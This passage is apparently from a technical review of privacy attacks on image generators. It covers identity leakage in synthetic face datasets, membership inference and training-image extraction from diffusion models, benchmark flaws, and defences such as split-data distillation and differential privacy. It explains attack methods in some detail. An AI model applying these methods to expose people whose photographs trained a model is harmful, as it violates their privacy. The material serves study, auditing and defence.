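The attack's success also depends on the recogniser, which correctly identified the person in 86.1% of real VGGFace2 photographs. Webster and colleagues built it by adding one trained layer to an existing network, and they expect a better recogniser to find more of the people whose faces trained the GAN. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a GAN does not reveal those people.

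In *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), Webster said that people could use the method to check whether somebody had trained a model on their data without consent. A positive result for one person would justify questioning the developer, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had used their face, since a look-alike in the training data could produce the same count.

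Researchers have also tested whether other kinds of model were trained on a particular person's photographs. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They gave it several photographs of a person and many names to choose from. If it picks the right name, it probably trained on captioned pictures of that person. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) instead measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs several photographs of the same person. Its scoring rule is hard to apply as printed, because it treats a high score as a sign both that the person was in the training data and that they were not.

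### Synthetic faces as a substitute for real ones

Some researchers now train face recognisers on generated faces to avoid using photographs collected without consent, but the generators that produce these faces were themselves trained on real ones. Science News, in *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?*, says such images "do not belong to any actual people". The Swiss research institute Idiap makes a stronger claim in its news item *improving biometric privacy with generative ai*, saying that one of its own datasets "eliminates the risk of exposing real individuals' identities".

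Two early studies of StyleGAN2, which was trained on the 70,000 portraits in FFHQ, disagreed about whether training faces reappear in its output. Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, concluded that it does not simply reproduce the people in FFHQ. Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021), in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, compared generated faces with real ones using five recognisers. With ArcFace and SphereFace, a generated face was on average closer to a real face than two real strangers were to each other. Two other recognisers showed the opposite, and a commercial one showed no difference.

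Tinsley and colleagues calculate that ArcFace would falsely match generated faces with people in the training data 6.6 times as often as with people outside it. Their experiment doesn't support that comparison, because all the real faces they used came from the training data. They also set StyleGAN2 to produce fairly typical faces, which might resemble everyone more, including people it never trained on.

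In *SynthProv*, Singh, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) tried to trace leaks to specific training photographs. Their program ranks the photographs by how close each is to a generated face, in both a recogniser's embedding space and StyleGAN2's latent space. This requires the generator, which the publisher of a synthetic dataset may not release.

### Real people in six synthetic datasets

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) needed only the images to check six synthetic datasets, some made with GANs and some with diffusion models, for people from the training data. They compared every synthetic face with every photograph used to train its generator, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset by eye. All six datasets contained faces that several observers unanimously judged to be people from the training data, in some cases with a different pose or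 lighting.

The visual check was necessary because the similarity scores alone prove little. Nearly every synthetic face had a match in the training data at a threshold with a false match rate of 0.01%. But FFHQ has 70,000 portraits, so even a face that belonged to nobody would match at least one of them about 99.9% of the time, if the comparisons are independent.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel discarded many of the high-scoring pairs because they were useless as evidence. Some showed young children, who are hard for both recognisers and people to tell apart. In others, the synthetic picture contained no face, or the likeness did not convince the observers. Their study shows that leaks exist, but it does not measure what share of synthetic faces depict real people.

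One of the six datasets was DCFace, whose makers had already removed the faces most similar to the training data. *Vec2Face* (2024), which presents a competing dataset, reports no leakage in DCFace or in its own faces, but 24.2% in another dataset, CemiFace. It counts a leak only when the similarity exceeds 0.7, and it compares DCFace with a different photo collection, WebFace4M, so both findings about DCFace can be right.

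### Retests in 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Real Faces* (2025) compared many synthetic datasets with CASIA-WebFace. Most synthetic faces were fairly far from their closest real match, but three datasets, including Vec2Face's, showed signs of leakage. One real photograph, of a person in a face mask, was among the top matches for seven datasets, which suggests a quirk of the recogniser. Some datasets had close matches in CASIA-WebFace even though their generators had not trained on it, possibly because collections of web photographs overlap.

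Several of the same researchers followed this up in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026). They tested nine synthetic datasets with a threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%. Almost every synthetic face matched somebody in CASIA-WebFace and somebody in WebFace4M, whether or not that collection had been used in making it. They call this "phantom leakage". The results also depended on the recogniser. For one pair of datasets, one recogniser matched 0.3% of the synthetic faces and another 97.4%.

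Their alternative, Scaled Overlap, compares how closely synthetic people resemble real people with how closely real strangers resemble one another. For each real person, the program finds the most similar other real person in the collection, averaging the similarity over five recognisers. It then finds the most similar real person for each synthetic person in the same way. Suppose four real people have nearest strangers at similarities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A synthetic person whose nearest real match is at 0.55 exceeds three of the four and scores 75. The dataset's score is the average over all its synthetic people, and a score above 50 means that they tend to be closer to real people than real people are to one another.

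| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | Used to make it? | Score for people | Score for single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 47.6 | 26.8 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 43.4 | 20.4 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | Yes | 38.8 | 21.3 |

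Only the first three pairs exceeded 50. CemiFace is a clear case, but IDNet scored less than ten points above a pair with no known connection, so its result is much weaker evidence.

In CemiFace, five of the 55 images of each supposedly synthetic person were copies of a real photograph. With those copies removed, the score for people was still about 89. CemiFace's generator was not trained on WebFace4M, but its makers used faces from that collection to specify whom it should draw. A leak can therefore come from the faces a developer feeds into a finished generator as well as from its training data.

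A dataset can have a low score and still contain individual leaks. Replacing 1% of a dataset that scores 20 with exact copies of real photographs would raise its score only to about 21. The scores below 50 for DCFace and IDiff-Face are therefore consistent with Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's finding that these datasets contain real people.

The best comparison is with real people left out of the generator's training. In *FaceKit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a StyleGAN3 generator on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients with rare diseases and held out 661 other patients. They set a similarity threshold that 5% of the held-out photographs passed when compared with the training data. Only 2.8% to 3.4% of the synthetic faces passed it, depending on the recogniser, so there was no sign that the generator reproduced its training patients' faces. This agrees with Webster and colleagues'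 findings, since the training data covered many people, with only about 1.4 photographs of each. On a measure of overall appearance, however, 8.6% of the synthetic images passed the equivalent threshold, so the generator may have reproduced something of the training photographs other than identity.

### Tracing the dataset and filtering the faces

An attacker may have access only to a recogniser trained on synthetic faces. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify first the synthetic dataset used to train such a recogniser, then the real collection behind that dataset. Their attack relies on the fact that training pushes the embeddings of different people apart, so those of people in the training data are farther apart than those of people in other datasets. It identified the synthetic dataset for all 11 recognisers tested.

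The attack correctly identified a collection of real faces used in training in 6 of the 11 cases. That is better than choosing at random among the seven candidates, but FFHQ was used to train the generators in seven cases, so an attacker who always answered "FFHQ" would have been right more often. The attack identifies only collections, so even a correct answer doesn't show which people's faces were used.

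Removing the riskiest faces from a synthetic dataset seems to have little effect on the accuracy of a recogniser trained on it. *HyperFace* (2024) removed faces that closely resembled people in FFHQ and retrained a recogniser, whose accuracy on five standard tests changed by less than half a percentage point. Choosing the similarity cut-off is harder, as the real people left in DCFace show. The check also requires the original photographs, as Jan Kautz of the chip maker Nvidia pointed out to MIT Technology Review. A company that buys a synthetic dataset without access to those photographs has to rely on the seller's filtering.

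## Membership inference and image extraction in diffusion models

Developers can delete a GAN's discriminator after training, which removes most of the information that could leak about the training photographs. A diffusion model has no equivalent component to delete, because the network that learned from the real photographs also generates the images. Releasing the model therefore exposes the information it retains about those photographs.

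### The noise-prediction test

The simplest attack repeats a single step of training. The attacker mixes a photograph x with known random noise ε, gives the mixture to the network, and measures how far the network's prediction ε̂ is from the noise that went in:

error(x, t) = ‖ε − ε̂(√āₜ · x + √(1 − āₜ) · ε, t)‖

If the error is below a threshold, the attacker calls the photograph a member, since training minimised this same error on the members.

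Suppose a training photograph has only two pixels, (0.6, −0.2), and the noise is (1, −0.5). At āₜ = 0.64, the photograph has a weight of 0.8 and the noise 0.6, so the network receives (1.08, −0.46). If the network predicts noise of (0.9, −0.4), the error is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. For a similar photograph outside the training set, the network might predict (0.6, −0.1) for the same noise, which gives an error of 0.57. A threshold of 0.3 would separate the two photographs.

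For this test, the attacker has to submit a noisy picture with a step number and read the predicted noise, which an ordinary image service does not allow. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, call access to such intermediate results grey-box. Anyone has this access to a model with public weights, such as Stable Diffusion.

The test depends heavily on the amount of noise, because the prediction is easy for any photograph when the noise is very light and hard for all of them when it is very heavy. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and found that the test worked best between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000. At step 100, the likelihood ratio attack found 71% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Averaging the error over several random noise samples and a mirrored copy of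 the picture raised the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 7% to 44%.

The leak also grew as the models improved during training. As the FID fell, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 7% to nearly 100%. But the likelihood ratio attack requires stand-in models, and the team estimates that training one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars. Later attacks don't need stand-in models.

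Weakening the noise can improve the test. Li, Chen and Fan's *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) describes an attack that measures how consistent the predictions are over several steps. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 4% of CIFAR-10 members with noise of normal strength and 30% with noise a tenth as strong.

### Testing the photograph without noise

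*Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) introduces SimA, an attack that gives the network a clean photograph as if it were a noisy one and measures the size of the predicted noise, ‖ε̂(x, t)‖. A small value suggests that the photograph was in the training set.

The reason lies in what a perfectly trained network would compute. Given a noisy picture, it would average all the training photographs that could have produced it, with the closest ones counting most, and treat the difference between the picture and that average as noise. At a low noise level σ, the weight of training photograph xᵢ is proportional to about

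exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

For a member, the average is nearly the photograph itself, so the predicted noise is close to zero.

Do and Alabi (2026) point out in *DIME* that SimA can misclassify a photograph as a member if it was never in the training set but happens to lie at the average of several photographs that were. DIME therefore adds a second quantity, the spread of the training photographs around their average. Do and Alabi prove that the squared distance from the tested photograph to the average, plus the spread, equals the expected squared distance between the tested photograph and a training photograph drawn at random with the weights above.

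Suppose each photograph is a single number, the training set is 0, 0.9 and 1.1, and σ is 0.1:

| Photograph tested | Member? | Weighted average | Squared distance to average | Spread | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.924 | 0.0006 | 0.0042 | 0.0048 |
| 1.0 | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | No | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |

Judged by distance alone, 1.0 looks more like a member than 0.9 does. The sum puts both members ahead of both non-members.

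Without the training photographs, the attacker cannot compute the spread directly. DIME estimates it by nudging the tested photograph in random directions and measuring how the predicted noise changes. If the photograph lies between two training photographs, a nudge towards one of them pulls the average the same way, and the predicted noise hardly changes. The attack needs as few as two queries to the network. It also needs some photographs known to be members or non-members to set the threshold, the noise level and the balance between the two terms, and an outsider may not have any known members. SimA's threshold and step number are also set using such photographs.

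### Results on faces, and why they disagree

Both teams tested small diffusion models trained from scratch on 30,000 CelebA portraits of 32 by 32 pixels, and used another 30,000 portraits as non-members. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Queries | Faces, Rao et al. | Faces, Do and Alabi | CIFAR-10, Rao et al. | CIFAR-10, Do and Alabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
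| Basic noise test | 1 | 32.6% | 5.7% | 23.8% | 6.6% |
| SimA | 1 | 42.4% | 8.9% | 35.7% | 14.1% |
| SimA, averaged over noisy copies | 30 | 60.2% | 12.9% | 44.6% | 16.1% |
| DIME | 2 | – | 11.6% | – | 30.9% |
| DIME | 31 | – | 18.8% | – | 50.8% |

DIME beats SimA in Do and Alabi's own tests, but the two papers' true-positive rates for SimA at a low false-positive rate differ by a factor of two to five. On faces, the models probably differed, since each team trained its own and SimA's AUC was 0.92 on one and 0.78 on the other. That can't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, where both teams attacked the same published model and got almost the same AUC, about 0.90. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate depends on the few highest-scoring non-members, and small differences in how a team tunes the attack can evidently change it a lot.

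Do and Alabi claim up to a threefold improvement over earlier methods on CIFAR-10, based on comparing their 50.8% with their own figure of 16.1% for SimA. Compared with the 44.6% that Rao and colleagues measured, the gain is about six percentage points.

### Fine-tuned models

Most people adapt an image generator by fine-tuning a finished model on a small collection of their own. The model then sees each picture many times, so membership is usually easier to detect. Rao and colleagues attacked the original Stable Diffusion model and versions they had fine-tuned on three collections, none made up of faces. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the averaged version of SimA found 70.3% of 416 Pokémon drawings, 52.4% of 2,500 photographs from the COCO collection and 6.2% of 10,000 photographs from Flickr. On the original model, which had trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, one-query SimA found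 3.2%.

Those attacks still require access to the network's noise predictions. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that only requires generating images, provided the attacker can choose both the starting noise and the text prompt.

Their attack exploits a flaw in how diffusion models train. At the last training step the picture should be pure noise, but in Stable Diffusion the photograph still has a weight of 0.068. Lian and colleagues argue that the model learns to use this faint remainder, so starting noise that contains a trace of a training photograph leads it back to that photograph. The attack has two steps:

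1. The attacker runs the denoising backwards on the public base model, which turns the photograph into starting noise that keeps some of its layout.
2. The attacker gives this noise and the photograph's caption to the fine-tuned model and measures the pixel distance between the result and the photograph. A small distance suggests a member.

On Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on four collections of 416 to 2,500 pictures, the attack found 14.0% to 21.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With ordinary random noise instead of the prepared noise, it found 5.0% to 10.5%, so the prepared noise accounts for more than half of the success. When Lian and colleagues used machine-written captions on three of the collections, the share of members found fell to between 4.8% and 6.8%. The share also fell, from about 20% to about 8%, when the base model used for the first step differed greatly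 from the one the target was built on.

None of the four collections consisted of faces. A model fine-tuned on a few dozen portraits of one person would presumably be at least as exposed, but these tests do not measure that case.

The size of the fine-tuning set probably affects the results more than the choice of attack. Both papers include SecMI, an older attack that compares the network's predictions at neighbouring noise levels. It found 14.4% of members in a model fine-tuned on 1,000 Flickr photographs and 5.1% in one fine-tuned on 10,000, although the two teams may also have trained for different lengths of time.

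### Recovering the photographs themselves

Extraction is a more serious breach than membership inference because the attacker recovers a training photograph from the model that they didn't already have.

Nasr and colleagues extracted images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model trained on 160 million pictures. They suspected the model was most likely to memorise pictures that appeared many times, so they used CLIP to find near-duplicates. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures as prompts and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in all.

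Different starting noise should make the generator produce different pictures, so the program flagged images as copies of a memorised photograph if at least ten of the 500 generated for one prompt were nearly identical. Measuring plain distance between whole images gave false alarms for pictures with the same grey background. To avoid this, the program cut each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between a pair of tiles, one from each image.

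The team then compared the flagged images with the training set. They counted an image as extracted if its normalised distance from a training picture was at most 0.15, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 38 on a scale from 0 to 255. This yielded 94 images. They found more near-copies by eye and report a total of 109, but they give the number of additional images as 13, which would make 107. The main subject was a recognisable person in 58% of the extracted images. In the paper's opening example, the prompt was just a public figure's name, and the generated image was almost identical to her Wikipedia portrait.

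Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. The team acknowledges that this partly reflects which pictures they tried to recover. But when they tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures instead, they recovered none.

Imagen, a larger model from Google, was more prone to reproducing its training pictures than Stable Diffusion. The team recovered 23 of Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated training pictures. That rate isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, because the 350,000 prompts used to test Stable Diffusion included those for pictures with far fewer duplicates. Better evidence is that Imagen also reproduced three of its 500 most unusual pictures, each of which appeared only once in the training data. Removing duplicates before training would therefore prevent many copies but not all.

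Extraction and membership inference tend to expose different photographs. On CIFAR-10, the members hardest to detect by inference were all duplicated pictures, since an identical copy could be in the training set whether or not the tested one was. The easiest to detect were the most unusual pictures. A much-republished press portrait is thus a likely target for extraction, while an odd snapshot is more exposed to membership inference. Extraction also succeeds for far fewer pictures than membership inference. From about a million images generated by the 16 CIFAR-10 models, the team recovered 1,280 training pictures, 2.5% of the collection.

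Their definition also leaves out identity leakage. Stable Diffusion could generate a new, recognisable picture of Barack Obama, but this did not count because it was not close to any single training photograph.

Since 2023, extraction has spread to the small fine-tuned models that people share online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method that uses these models' published weights. It argues that the usual protections help little, because an attacker with the weights can bypass safeguards that act only during image generation, and filtering the training data is impractical when someone has only a few pictures.

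Version 6 of Midjourney, a newer commercial service, also appears to have memorised images. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten of these, many of them of recognisable celebrities, along with 74 from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Are the attacks only telling two collections apart?

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, argue that published success rates for these attacks are inflated for two reasons. Researchers often attack models that were trained for hundreds of passes over a small collection, whereas commercial-scale models are trained on most pictures only once or twice. In some tests, the members and non-members also come from different collections, so an attack can succeed by recognising the collection.

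Liang and You checked the second problem with a classifier that uses only the pictures, not the diffusion model. They compared it with three attacks based on the model's prediction error, on their benchmark, CopyMark. The attack columns give the share of members found on fresh test pictures, with the threshold set beforehand for a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the share of members the picture classifier found, with its false-positive rate in brackets. LAION is the web collection on which Stable Diffusion was trained.

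| Members / non-members | Passes through the data | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI | Picture classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces / FFHQ faces | 500 | 7.0% | 2.5% | 50.2% | 99.3% (0.9%) |
| LAION / COCO | 1 | 31.0% | 34.2% | 20.7% | 90.0% (11.6%) |
| LAION / LAION | 1 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 45.9% (39.4%) |

The face test is the most damaging because a program that had no information about the model separated the two face collections almost perfectly. PFAMI's 50% there is therefore no evidence that it can detect training photographs. In the last row, where both groups come from LAION, all three attacks fall to the 1% expected from guessing. Dubinski (2024) had also found, in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, that attacks on Stable Diffusion did much worse on a fairer dataset.

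An attack that trains a classifier on the model's gradients did somewhat better. When members and non-members both came from LAION, it flagged 70% of members but also 27% of non-members. The gradients seem to contain some information about membership, but far too little to accuse a company of using a particular photograph.

The same flaw appears in later work. Li, Chen and Fan's test on Stable Diffusion takes its members from LAION and its non-members from COCO. *GenAI Confessions* compares real training images with controls made by a different image generator, and a classifier might also learn to tell those apart.

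This part of the objection does not apply to the main tests of SimA, Noise as a Probe and DIME, because they split a single collection into members and non-members. The exception is the test of SimA and DIME on a large public model trained on ImageNet. Its non-members come from ImageNetV2, a later collection designed to resemble the original, so part of the 15% to 22% success rate in that test could come from differences between the two collections.

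Rao and colleagues also tried the hardest case, the original Stable Diffusion with members and non-members both drawn from LAION. They filtered the non-members by image quality and how well they matched their captions. PIA found only 4.2% of members and SimA 3.2%, compared with 1.2% for PIA in Liang and You's test. PIA's rate may have been higher here because the filtering left some difference between the groups, or because Rao and colleagues tuned the attacks better.

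The over-training objection is weaker for fine-tuned models, which people do in practice train for many passes on small collections, but it applies fully to the face results. DIME's 18.8% comes from a small model trained on 30,000 tiny portraits, so it is weak evidence of whether a large public model would reveal one portrait among hundreds of millions of pictures.

### Split data and distillation

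One family of defences divides the training photographs into two halves and trains a separate network on each. Each photograph is a member for one network and a non-member for the other. The service can alternate between the two networks while denoising an image, so that neither network's memorization of a photograph determines the result. PrivGAN split its training data for a similar reason. Alternating protects the photographs only while the networks stay private, because an attacker who has both can test a photograph on each and use the lower error.

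Distillation combines the two networks into one that the developer can publish. The new network, called the student, does not train to predict the actual noise in a photograph from A. It trains to match the prediction of the network that never saw that photograph:

loss = ‖ε̂_B(xₜ, t) − ε̂_student(xₜ, t)‖²

xₜ is the noisy photograph and ε̂_B the prediction of the network trained on B. Photographs from B use the network trained on A in the same way. In the two-pixel example, ordinary training pulls the prediction towards the true noise, (1, −0.5). The network that had not seen the photograph predicted (0.6, −0.1), and a student that copies this has an error of 0.57, the same as for a non-member.

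The protection fails for a portrait with copies in both halves, because the student then learns from a network that trained on it. Different photographs of one person cause a milder version of the problem, which a developer could reduce by putting all of a person's photographs in the same half. Each network also learns from only half of the data, which may lower image quality. Neither method offers a guarantee like that of differential privacy.

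A defence that stops one attack may not stop another. Lian and colleagues tested a method that monitors memorisation during training and adjusts training to reduce it. Combined with random cropping and flipping of the training pictures, it cut SecMI's success rate on COCO photographs from 17.0% to 1.9%, but Noise as a Probe still found 17.9% of members, down from 22.9%. A distilled student would also need testing against attacks that do not use the noise-prediction error.

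In Do and Alabi's tests on 1,000 CelebA portraits, differentially private training stopped every attack they tried. DIME found 22.4% of members on the unprotected model, but no attack found more than 1.8% on the protected ones. The paper's main results do not show how this training affected the quality of the generated faces.

### Showing that a model used someone's images

The same tests can help the people in the photographs. Do and Alabi suggest that an auditor could use them to check whether a company's model still reflects someone's data after a deletion request. Photographers and artists may also want to use them to check whether a company trained a model on their work.

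A membership inference attack can rarely show that one particular photograph was used for training, because some pictures are easy for any model to reconstruct, but it can give strong evidence about a large set. If a threshold has a false-positive rate of 1%, about 10 of 1,000 unused photographs should fall below it by chance. If the company did use the photographs and the attack finds 3.2% of members, as SimA did on the original Stable Diffusion, about 32 will fall below it. The probability of 32 or more doing so by chance is below one in ten million, assuming that the photographs are independent.

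*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to prove that a model was stolen. The developer keeps a secret list of training images. If someone else's model reconstructs them suspiciously well, it is probably a copy. For each image, the program adds noise at 50 random levels, reconstructs the picture from each noisy version in one step, and takes the 25th percentile of the errors as the image's score. It then counts the scores that fall below a threshold set for non-members, and the probability of getting that result by chance must be below one in a million. The suspect model must also differ clearly from independent reference models. Jiang and colleagues name CDI as a method that pools evidence similarly for data owners.

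The calculation depends on the false-positive rate. If the threshold flags 3% of this photographer's unused pictures instead of 1%, then chance alone predicts 30 flagged pictures out of 1,000, and finding 30 is not evidence that the company used them. Liang and You's objection to the benchmarks also applies to a rate measured on other people's photographs. The owner would need a comparison set of similar pictures that the company could not have used, such as unpublished ones from the same sessions. A picture agency might have hundreds of photographs of both kinds, but few private individuals do.

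Even a sound positive result from a membership test may not win a copyright case. Liang and You note that copyright law requires proof of substantial similarity between the two works, and the test produces only a yes or no. A near-copy recovered by extraction is much closer to the evidence a court would want, but Nasr and colleagues had to generate 175 million images to find about a hundred near-copies.
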